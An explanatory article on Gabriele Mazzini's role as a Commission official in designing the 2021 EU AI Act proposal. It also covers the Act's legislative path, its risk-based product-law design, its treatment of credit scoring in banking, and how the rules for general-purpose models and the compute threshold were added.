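# Gabriele Mazzini and the drafting of the EU AI Act

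## Mazzini's role in the Commission and how an EU law is made

Gabriele Mazzini is a lawyer and former official of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. He worked on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and his biographies describe him as its architect and lead author. He left the Commission in July 2024, a few weeks before the Act entered into force, and has since publicly criticised the law.

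Civil servants draft laws everywhere, but who drafts them matters more in the EU, because only the Commission may propose a law. Its officials set the structure, vocabulary and default answers of the text. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then amend it. Mazzini objects to much of what Parliament and the Council added to the AI Act, so judging his complaints requires knowing which parts were originally his.

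Mazzini studied law at the Catholic University in Milan and took a doctorate in criminal law at Pavia. According to a speaker biography, the European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, he worked at the EU's Court of Justice from 2001 to 2003 and in the European Parliament's Legal Service from 2004 to 2009. He then moved to the United States, where he took a master's degree in law (LLM) at Harvard and stayed until 2017. For five of those years he worked for the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme in sub-Saharan Africa founded by the economist Jeffrey Sachs. He was its Associate General Counsel, based in New York, according to EY's *Gabriele Mazzini*. He also helped start-ups in energy and emergency communications. In *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview with the business-school researcher Sampsa Samila in the summer of 2024, he said the villages project gave him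 his interest in technology policy. In August 2017 he joined the Commission, where he worked in its digital department, DG CONNECT.

### From a strategy to a proposal, 2018–2021

The Commission's AI policy began in April 2018 with a Communication, a policy paper without legal force. According to his biography, Mazzini contributed to the Commission's AI initiatives from that paper onwards. The Commission did not want a law at that stage. *The European Union's AI Act*, by Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, attributes this to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was only then taking effect and which officials could hardly present as already out of date. Smuha coordinated the expert group that the Commission set up instead of legislating, and Yeung was a member.

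That group had 52 members, about half of them from industry. In April 2019 it published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, among them human oversight, data governance and transparency. In June 2019 it recommended new legal safeguards, stricter where the risk was greater.

A few weeks later, Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for President of the Commission, promised in *A Union that strives for more* (2019) that there would be AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. Smuha and Yeung think nobody will ever know whether the experts' advice prompted the pledge. Mazzini also dates the start of the legislative process to this point. His lecture slides, *EU AI Act* (2025), list a "2019 political mandate" as the first entry under the proposal. The decision to regulate was von der Leyen's, but Mazzini told the investor Rhys Spence, in *The inside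 story of the EU's AI Act*, that he had already spent years on the legal implications of AI when the Commission decided to regulate, and that this left him well placed to contribute.

The hundred days produced a White Paper, which sets out options and invites comment, rather than a bill. It was published on 19 February 2020, and Mazzini co-authored it, according to the European Angel Summit biography. The White Paper divided AI systems into high-risk and all others, and suggested that high-risk systems should pass a check before sale, much as toys and medical devices do. The biography mentions the public consultation that followed but does not describe a particular task for him in it. Respondents largely supported regulation, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), the introduction to the proposal.

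That reading of the consultation had already drawn criticism inside the Commission. Before making a major proposal, officials must write an impact assessment, a study of the policy options and their costs, and submit it to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal quality-control body. The Board rejected the first draft after a meeting on 16 December 2020 (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). It wanted a more balanced discussion of the consultation results, with more weight for small firms and minority views. It asked how the drafters had chosen the four prohibited practices and the list of high-risk systems. It also doubted that they had shown whether fixed compliance costs would keep small companies out of the market. DG CONNECT resubmitted the assessment in February 2021, and the Board approved it on 22 March, though it still complained that the cost figures lacked sources. Mazzini later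 voiced a similar worry about small companies.

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021.

### From a proposal to a law

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure set out in Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Mazzini told diplomats in Geneva in April 2024 that without a Commission proposal there is essentially no legislation to adopt, according to the machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024). For example, Parliament passed a resolution in October 2020 that contained the full text of a regulation on the ethics of AI, but it could not table that text as a bill and could only recommend that the Commission propose legislation. The Commission did so six months later, with a text it had written itself.

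After the Commission publishes a proposal, Parliament and the Council work on it separately. In Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees jointly led work on the AI Act, and three other committees contributed. In the Council, a working party of national officials discussed the proposal under four successive presidencies (Portugal, Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic). The Council calls its resulting negotiating position a general approach.

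According to Mazzini, the Council wanted a narrower definition of AI, simpler compliance and more room for national security and the police, while Parliament wanted a wider scope and stronger safeguards. Smuha and Yeung, who are far less sympathetic to the original proposal, describe the split similarly. Both legislatures still argued within the framework of the first draft, and Smuha and Yeung note that even Parliament kept its foundation, which treats AI as a matter of product safety.

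A proposal becomes law only if Parliament and Council approve the same text. Mazzini and Bagni (2023), in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector*, explain that they usually reach one through trilogues, informal meetings where representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021), the practice goes back to three-way meetings in 1994, after Parliament had gained the power to co-decide laws and the two institutions needed a quicker way to agree. If a trilogue ends in agreement, lawyers and translators tidy the text, Parliament and Council formally vote on it, and the EU publishes the law in its Official Journal.

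The Commission's role in trilogues directly affects how much of the final Act Mazzini and his colleagues helped write. Mazzini and his co-author, the researcher Filippo Bagni, wrote in November 2023 that the Commission has no decision-making role in trilogues and acts "solely to provide technical support". This is correct as a description of who votes. The European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into the transparency of trilogues in 2015, similarly described Parliament and Council as negotiating "assisted by the Commission".

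The word "solely" is harder to defend, because the treaty gives the Commission leverage that a mere adviser lacks. Until the conciliation stage at the end of the procedure, the Council can amend a proposal against the Commission's will only by unanimity, and the Commission may change its proposal at any time before the Council has acted. Political scientists who study trilogues therefore treat the Commission as a bargaining party with its own preferences. People who worked on the AI Act describe the Commission's role similarly. Tatjana Evas, a legal officer in Mazzini's department, was a key member of the Commission's "drafting and negotiating team", according to Lexxion's *Tatjana Evas*. When Samila asked Mazzini about the dividing line between ordinary general-purpose AI models and those that carry extra duties, he replied that it was a question "we had to answer very quickly", and that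 an American executive order had played a key role in "our thinking".

That "we" is loose, and in a spoken interview it may mean the EU as a whole. In the same answer, Mazzini says Parliament and Council decided to have such rules at all. Most likely, the legislatures made the political choices and Commission officials supplied much of the substance that made those choices workable. When he wrote with Bagni, Mazzini was a serving official and negotiations were still under way, so the only claim he could comfortably publish was one of purely technical support.

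### "Architect and lead author"

Commission proposals carry no byline, so the title of lead author has to come from other sources, mostly Mazzini's own biographies. Euroconf's *Gabriele Mazzini* (2024), a speaker page for a conference at Harvard that February, calls him the architect and lead author of the proposal, as do his 2025 slides. The European Angel Summit biography says only that he "designed and co-drafted" the text. It is undated but probably comes from an earlier year, since it treats the proposal as his most recent work. EY calls him architect and lead author of the Act itself, and Spence's headline introduces him as the person who wrote it. These larger claims cannot be right, given the changes Parliament and the Council made in the two and a half years after the proposal.

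Several of Mazzini's colleagues share credit for the 2021 draft. Lucilla Sioli was the director responsible for AI policy, including the AI Act, according to ISES's *Lucilla Sioli*. Below her, Kilian Gross headed the unit for AI policy development, and ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross* credits the whole unit with both the White Paper and the proposal. Gross took over on 16 January 2020, only five weeks before the White Paper appeared, so people who were there before him must have done much of the thinking in it. That fits Mazzini's claim to co-authorship but doesn't prove it. Yordanka Ivanova was on the team that drafted the proposal, according to OECD's *Yordanka Ivanova*. Outside consultants supplied evidence on costs in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu, 2021), but they reported to a different unit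 and had a different official as their contact.

Evas's role is the hardest to reconcile with calling Mazzini the Act's "author". According to her biography, she oversaw technical requirements, standardisation, conformity assessment and market surveillance. These make up most of the rules for high-risk systems, which Mazzini told the Geneva audience take up about 90 per cent of the Act. Her biography does not separate the drafting from the later negotiation, so she may have done more of this work after 2021 than before. Even so, her role makes it difficult to believe that one man wrote most of the text.

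Mazzini said in Geneva that "we have not invented anything" in the requirements for high-risk systems, and that the drafters had borrowed some of them from the expert group's guidelines. The Act's overall model came from existing EU product law.

The drafters worked under people who could overrule them. The Scrutiny Board could delay the file but had no say over policy, because the College of Commissioners decides on initiatives and their objectives, according to the European Commission's page about the Board. DG CONNECT also had to consult other departments, which it could do once the Board approved the file on 22 March 2021. That left thirty days for the rest of the Commission to comment and for the College to adopt the text. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes new rules on artificial intelligence* describes two commissioners, Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, then presenting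 it to the press as their own policy.

There is little independent confirmation of Mazzini's role. Mathilde Androuët, a member of the European Parliament, called him the Commission's lead author in a written question, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Androuët, 2024), but her source for his views was a Bloomberg column. Samila calls him "chief architect and lead author" when introducing an interview with him, and may simply be repeating his biography. Smuha and Yeung's history of the Act's origins, the most independent of these accounts, does not name any of the officials who drafted it. The best witness is Radka Sibille of the EU's delegation in Geneva, who introduced Mazzini in April 2024 as someone "at the origins of the whole process". She worked in another part of the EU's administration and had no need to flatter him, but she was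 giving a welcome speech, where people don't usually describe roles precisely.

Where he used the title also gives it some credibility. At the Harvard conference he was still the Commission's AI Act team leader, and he shared a panel with Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the Act through Parliament, so printing an invented role would have been risky.

The evidence supports calling Mazzini an "architect" more than an "author". He was very probably the leading figure among the officials who designed the proposal, but he wrote it with others, for commissioners who had already promised a law. Nobody has documented which articles he drafted.

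### Timeline of the Act

Most of these dates come from Mazzini's slides. The Council took nearly twenty months to settle its position, and Parliament took almost twenty-six. Their negotiators then reached an agreement in under six months, in four trilogue meetings by Mazzini's count.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach |
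| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| July–December 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission meet in trilogues |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators announce a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the agreed text |
| May 2024 | The Council gives its final approval |
| 12 July 2024 | The Official Journal publishes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

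## How the 2021 proposal was designed

The Commission proposal sorts AI systems into risk categories by their intended purpose, and the category determines the duties. The provider, meaning the company or public body that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, states that purpose. For example, the same text-classification program can carry no new duties if its provider sells it as a spam filter but be high-risk if the provider sells it for screening job applications.

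The drafters took this test from product safety law, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*. Its weak point is that it relies on the provider's own description. Under the final Act, the intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, points out that a careful provider can word these to avoid some of the rules, or even the whole Act.

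Two provisions limit this. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a customer who uses a low-risk system for a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. But the duty to plan for misuse applies only once a system is high-risk, and the rule on customers moves those duties away from the provider who wrote the careful instructions. The test also assumes that a system has a fairly definite purpose, which became a problem with general-purpose models.

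### The four levels

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) names four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

The proposal banned four practices as unacceptable. Two were subliminal manipulation and exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, where either was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The other two were social scoring by public authorities and, with some exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places. Mazzini gave Samila the example of a voice-activated toy that encourages children to behave badly.

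Under the proposal, a system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an independent check before sale, as many medical devices did. It was also high-risk if its purpose appeared in Annex III, a list of stand-alone uses such as recruitment. Providers could sell high-risk systems only after meeting a set of requirements.

At the third level, the only duty is to inform people. A company that runs a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did so. Everything else, including the spam filter, carries no new duties, though providers may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

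Mazzini notes on his 2025 slides that the levels are not mutually exclusive. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also identify itself as a machine. Sousa e Silva goes further and counts only two real levels, prohibited and high-risk, because the duty to inform applies whatever a system's risk class. This describes how the law works more accurately than the familiar four-level model.

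### Why the drafters used product law

In his slides, Mazzini describes the proposal as "99% product legislation", with a few simple rules added for prohibited and limited-risk AI. The figure is clearly approximate, and he himself makes an exception for the rules on biometric identification. Those rules restrict what the police may do, and the Commission based them on the treaty article on data protection rather than the one on the internal market.

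The product law he means is the New Legislative Framework, the EU's usual model for regulating goods such as toys and machinery. The legislature writes only general requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. If a manufacturer follows the official standards, its product is legally presumed to meet those requirements.

This model suited the drafters for several reasons. Much AI was already built into products that these laws covered, and Mazzini and Bagni give medical devices as an example. The existing procedure for those products could include the AI requirements. The model also kept technical detail out of the law. Mazzini told Samila that relying on standards was meant to balance safety against innovation, since developers could keep finding their own solutions. Member states could also give the work to authorities they already had.

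For a high-risk system, the path to market in the proposal runs as follows.

1. The provider meets the requirements. It must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system and have it keep logs, give users adequate information, make human oversight possible, and reach a proper level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. To show how it has done this, it can follow technical standards, or find its own solution based on general engineering knowledge.
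3. It carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For nearly all the uses in Annex III the provider does this itself. Remote biometric identification was the exception and could need an outside assessor, as do AI components of products that already have one.
4. It affixes the CE mark, the same mark that appears on toys and appliances, and enters Annex III systems in a public EU database.
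5. After the sale it monitors the system and reports serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can investigate, order corrections and impose fines. A substantial change to the system means a new assessment.

The third step, self-assessment, is the most debatable. The Commission defended it by arguing that the sector was innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. It could also cite its consultation, in which more than half of respondents with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, wanted self-assessment combined with later checks. Those associations represent the companies that would be assessing themselves, so their support is weak evidence that the method works. Self-assessment also makes the system depend heavily on the authorities in the fifth step, for which the Commission expected each member state to need between 1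 and 25 full-time staff.

Product law also shaped how the drafters justified the proposal. Recital 2 of the draft says that differing national rules would fragment the single market. The University of Aberdeen, responding to the draft, objected that most of the reasoning was about the market, although the law was supposed to put people first. Mazzini does not really dispute this description. When Samila asked what had motivated the Commission, he began with harmonised rules and free circulation, and presented minimum standards of safety and non-discrimination as what makes people trust goods from elsewhere in the EU. The drafters had little choice, because the treaties give the EU no general power to legislate on fundamental rights.

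### A worked example: a bank's credit-scoring system

Mazzini and Bagni's 2023 article applies the proposal to the example of a bank that builds a machine-learning system to estimate whether loan applicants will repay.

They divide financial uses of AI into three groups. Some systems affect whether people can get a service, such as credit scoring and the assessment of applicants for life and health insurance, and these can affect rights such as housing or health. Others personalise services, for example by recommending investments. The rest, including high-frequency trading, stress tests and pricing strategies, concern purely economic interests. Trading algorithms don't determine who can get a service, so the Commission left them out of Annex III, which does include credit scoring. The credit scoring entry covers only natural persons, so a system that scores companies falls outside it.

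The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, read the entry as covering scores used to grant loans but not the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. However, banking rules also require banks to use the ratings from those models in their lending decisions, so the Authority expected the AI Act to affect capital models indirectly.

A bank that builds and runs a high-risk system has the duties of both a provider and a user (a "deployer" in the final Act). The EU's main banking directive already sets detailed rules for banks on governance and risk, so the drafters tried to avoid making them do the same work twice.

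| How the bank meets the duty | As provider | As user |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with banking law is enough | Quality management system | Monitoring how the system operates |
| The bank handles it together with its banking-law duties | Risk management, technical documentation, logs, conformity assessment, monitoring after launch, incident reports | Keeping logs |
| Banking law gives no relief | Data quality, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Following the instructions for use |

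The proposal made the financial supervisors responsible for market surveillance too. In December 2021 the European Central Bank, which supervises certain banks directly, objected that its mandate to keep banks sound does not extend to checking products. It also asked for a clearer line between the assessment before launch and the checks afterwards.

The Council accepted both points in its general approach, and they remain in the final Act. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, the national financial supervisor checks banks' AI systems after launch unless the member state picks another authority, and it passes on to the European Central Bank any information relevant to the Bank's work. Recital 158, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets supervisors make these checks part of their normal supervision of banks. The provider remains responsible for the assessment before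 launch.

#### What Parliament and the Council changed

Both legislatures added life and health insurance to the high-risk list. The EU's insurance authority had argued against this, but the addition does not clearly depart from the original design, since Mazzini and Bagni group these systems with credit scoring for the same reason. They do not explain why the Commission listed only credit scoring. The final list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in both kinds of insurance.

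Parliament excluded systems for detecting financial fraud from the credit-scoring entry, and the final Act keeps this exclusion. *Recital 58* also confirms that models for calculating capital requirements are not high-risk, in line with the Banking Authority's reading. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in 2026, a system that both detects fraud and assesses borrowers is exempt from the high-risk category only if fraud detection is its main intended purpose, according to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry on Mondaq. The firm adds that insurers get no equivalent exception.

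The proposal had also exempted small providers that built a credit-scoring system for their own use. Parliament deleted this exemption after some stakeholders had argued for "same activity, same risks, same rules", and the final Annex III does not contain it. Their argument is strong, because a wrongly refused loan harms the applicant whatever the lender's size. But Mazzini later wanted more relief of this kind. In 2024 he told Samila that the Act's help for small companies had not been bold enough, and suggested exempting some firms from certain rules until they reached a certain size, which his own draft had done only for these credit-scoring systems.

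The Council also extended most of the relief for banks to all institutions regulated under EU financial services law, while Parliament largely kept it to banks. The final Act follows the Council on who benefits but gives them less relief. Under *Article 17*, as published by the European Commission, complying with financial law still counts as having a quality management system, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting. Credit bureaus that are not under financial supervision must follow the full set of rules, according to slides published by the Bank of Finland.

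A more general change in the final Act exempts some systems from the high-risk category even though their use is listed in Annex III, for instance if they do not materially influence a decision. AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator, says this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Scoring a person's credit is profiling almost by definition, so the change makes no difference to the bank.

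### Early criticism of the design

Some of the main objections came at an academic conference on 31 May 2021, within six weeks of the proposal's publication. Ruzzi summarises the conference in *Report on the Conference "AI Regulation in the EU"*. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, argued that the proposal fixed in advance which technologies and practices counted as risky, whereas protecting human rights requires looking at each system in its setting. He suggested a case-by-case assessment modelled on the one that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law similarly argued that a system's danger may depend on its training data or on where people use it, so somebody should keep reassessing it.

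For example, two banks can state the same intended purpose for their credit-scoring systems, and the systems fall into the same risk category even if one was trained on data that put a minority at a disadvantage. The requirements on data and risk management are supposed to catch this, but under the proposal the bank itself would check whether its system met them.

Mazzini comes closest to answering this in his interview with Samila. He said a legal framework needs a "black-and-white approach" because companies must know whether the rules apply to them. He added that under the EU's constitutional order the legislature has to settle the essential elements of a law, which limits how far the executive can adapt it later. This also helps explain why, as Fanucci had noticed, the Commission could add uses to Annex III by itself but could not add to the list of bans. Mazzini's argument is a fair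 defence of having lists, but it does not explain why the drafters couldn't also have required an assessment of each case.

Parliament and the Council eventually did this for some systems. The final Act requires certain deployers, including those that use AI for credit scoring, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system. Mazzini doesn't seem to see this as an improvement, since in his slides he lists increased obligations on deployers as one reason the Act became too complex.

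Other speakers also got some of what they wanted. Giorgio Resta of Roma Tre University asked why the ban on social scoring covered public authorities but not companies, and the final ban covers both. Mireille Hildebrandt, a professor in Brussels, wanted the high-risk requirements to apply to all emotion recognition and biometric categorisation because these techniques are unreliable. The final Annex III includes emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics.

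Nicolas Petit of the European University Institute found a contradiction in the definition of AI. According to the recitals, the definition would be flexible and based on what software does, but the text relied on an annex of specific techniques. Paul Nemitz, a senior Commission official, defended the broad wording at the same conference as the only kind that would last. Mazzini later conceded to Samila that even experts do not agree on what AI is. The final Act dropped the annex of techniques.

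### The aims Mazzini says he started from

In August 2025 Mazzini showed a Swiss audience a slide headed "My original objectives & ideas". He had wanted to be "grounded & humble", act on proper evidence, build on existing law, concentrate on the overall framework, cover a limited number of uses with some flexibility, and keep implementation in mind. At the end of the slide he wrote that "less is more" and that one law cannot solve every problem with AI.

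The proposal fits some of these aims better than others. It built on existing law, as its treatment of medical devices and banks shows, but the evidence for its list of high-risk systems, Annex III, was weaker. The Commission wrote that the list contained only systems whose risks had already appeared or probably would soon, but its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board had asked how the drafters chose them.

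Annex III looks modest compared with imposing requirements on every AI system, an option the Commission had considered. But its 21 entries covered uses in schools, workplaces, welfare offices, police stations, border posts and courts. The final Act has 25 entries in the same eight areas, so at least in this part of the law, Parliament and the Council extended a list that was already broad.

"Less is more" is hardest to reconcile with the decision to write one horizontal law, meaning a law that applies across sectors. Mazzini and Bagni report the Commission's conclusion that this was "the most appropriate course of action" and explain the choice without criticising it. A horizontal law can still be modest if it imposes duties on only a few uses, which is probably how Mazzini would resolve the conflict. But it also has to fit every sector it covers. Mazzini and Bagni cite eleven paragraphs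 in which the proposal needed special provisions for financial institutions, although Annex III contained only one financial use.

The slide dates from a year after Mazzini left the Commission, when he was already criticising the Act, and people tend to remember their original plans as closer to their current views than they were. The 2021 memorandum gives some support for his account, since it describes the proposal as "limited to the minimum necessary requirements". However, EU law requires the Commission to show that its proposals are proportionate, so officials would have written something similar whatever they intended.

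In 2021 the Commission assessed and rejected the option of regulating sector by sector. Mazzini now favours something close to that. Neither the memorandum nor his 2023 article contains any sign that he did then, although both were unsuitable places for an official to record a disagreement.

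## How rules for general-purpose models were added

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, as Mazzini confirmed to Samila. Its risk categories depended on a system's intended purpose, but general-purpose models have no single purpose. Different companies can build the same model into a translation app, a game or a tool that ranks job applicants. The Mozilla Foundation, presenting a policy brief by a group of AI researchers, pointed out that a system designed without a specific use would automatically fall outside the high-risk category.

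Under the proposal, a small firm that used another company's model to build a tool for ranking job applicants would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. The company that trained the model would have much of the information the firm needed to do this, but no duties of its own. The drafters saw part of this problem and wrote in recital 60 that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with the companies that use them, but recitals explain a law without imposing obligations.

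Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that the proposal was already out of date when it appeared in April 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, in June 2020. They blame path dependence, since the Commission kept to the approach it had chosen in its White Paper of February 2020. This is a fair criticism of the draft that Mazzini led, although GPT-3 still had a waiting list when the proposal appeared and few people outside the field had used it.

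### From Article 4b to the December compromise

The Council began to address general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an article on general-purpose AI to its draft, mainly to confirm that such systems fell outside the Act. The French presidency reversed this in May 2022 and proposed duties for them. Those duties became Article 4b of the general approach, which the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

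Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that companies might use in high-risk ones. The Commission would first adapt the high-risk requirements to these systems through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under the supervision of the member states. Providers would then have to meet the adapted requirements, unless their instructions excluded every high-risk use and they had made that exclusion in good faith. The Mozilla brief praised the Council's broad definition but warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

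Parliament instead wrote duties for the developers of "foundation models" into the law itself. Under Article 28b of its June 2023 position, these duties would apply before anyone built the models into a product. Parliament wanted to cover the whole value chain, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), which relies on Kai Zenner, an adviser to the member of Parliament Axel Voss. Developers would have to test their models for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, so that they could catch faults such as language bias early, whatever product the model ended up in.

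Rules for general-purpose models became one of the most disputed subjects of the trilogues. Gstrein and colleagues list France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's position in autumn 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers instead regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The presidency concluded that Articles 4b and 28b covered different parts of the value chain but seemed to have the same aims. Its compromise mainly targeted models, as Parliament wanted, and kept the legal duties short, leaving the detail to codes of practice. The presidency also split the models into two tiers and asked the other governments whether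 they could accept this. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon.

Several important points changed between that draft and the final Act.

| | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the upper tier | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A second threshold | One factor the Commission considers when it designates a model |
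| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Duty to mark AI-generated content | Providers of models | Providers of AI systems |
| How the Commission updates the thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block |

### What providers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including records of the computing power and energy used. It must give information about the model to the firms that build on it, which directly addresses the small recruitment firm's problem. It must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content.

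Mazzini told Samila that providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not from the two on copyright. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

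### The compute threshold

The upper tier covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate this figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

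Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

- A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.
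- A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

These figures match two models that Meta released in 2024, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller model would also have exceeded the threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. Mazzini made the same point to Samila when he called FLOP a "combined parameter" that accounts for both a model's size and the amount of its training data.

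Mazzini described compute as "the only somewhat clear criterion" for separating the two tiers. He said the choice was influenced by the American executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Spanish presidency used the same number four weeks later, which supports his account. But the final threshold is ten times lower, and he did not explain why. The difference matters for models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which would have stayed below the American threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the EU still uses a compute threshold.

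The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of what the model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same capabilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss some capable models. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a power that Mazzini considered crucial to keeping the law up to date. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, data, test results and number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

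### Mazzini's criticism of the addition

In the summer of 2024 Mazzini described these rules to Samila without much complaint, but a year later he was far more critical. He told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 12 September 2025 that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws, as quoted in English in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* He said ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". The mandates of Parliament and the Commission were due to end in 2024, and everyone wanted to show voters a law before then. In his earlier conversation with Spence, he had also complained that some policymakers focused too much on "extreme, hypothetical risks".

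In his slides from August 2025, Mazzini calls the rules on general-purpose models "vague" and says they leave essential details to the code of practice. He counts over 50 pages for the code, 35 for the Commission's guidelines on these models and 13 for the template for summarising training content.

People with very different interests support the claim that the process was rushed. Zenner, who worked on the law in Parliament, told GZERO Media in *Europe’s AI Act* that "we wanted to be first with a flashy AI law". *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, compared the process to building a plane in flight. Clegg says he warned members of Parliament at the time. Meta, his employer then, stood to be regulated, but Zenner had no such interest, and the changes in the last ten days of negotiation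 fit what both men describe.

The claim that ChatGPT prompted the rules is weaker. Mazzini told Samila that Parliament and the Council felt they had to act once ChatGPT emerged, and Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers noticed the gap after its release. Neither account fits the Council's dates. Twenty-seven governments could not have negotiated Article 4b in the six days after ChatGPT's release, and according to Silicon Continent's own summary of the interview, the Council was a week from finishing its draft when ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT more plausibly explains the form the rules took, because Article 4b had no upper tier, concept of systemic risk or compute threshold, and negotiators settled those parts later under pressure.

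Not everyone who wanted rules for these models had apocalyptic scenarios in mind. Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, well-known critics of talk about AI causing human extinction, helped write the Mozilla brief. It focused on harms that models had already caused and on who could prevent them. If a fault comes from the training data, a company that merely builds on the model often cannot fix it, and exempting the developer leaves that company with all the responsibility. This should matter to Mazzini, who worries about the burden on small companies, because most of the firms downstream are much smaller than the developers. The final Act gave the researchers only part of what they wanted, since they had asked for strict treatment of a broad category of models and the duties to assess and reduce risk apply only to the most capable ones.

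His complaint about the code of practice also seems inconsistent with his own design, which similarly left the details of the high-risk requirements to technical standards. He could reply that standards bodies have long-established procedures, while the AI Office had to organise a new process and finish it within about a year. Fredrik Erixon, an economist who remembers Mazzini as a thoughtful official, calls that process "tormenting" in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* But he rejects the implication that the Act's problems all lie in the model rules, and sees big problems in its basic legal concepts too. Silicon Continent likewise points out that the broad high-risk categories predate the rush.

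### The rules in practice, 2025–26

The duties for models took effect on 2 August 2025, a few weeks after the code of practice was ready. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

The code has not removed the vagueness that Mazzini complained of. Its safety chapter, for example, commits providers to allocating four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's digital department published a study of how to interpret that one commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which includes a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for providers. A company may therefore have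 to read the Act, the code and a commentary on the code to learn what the law expects.

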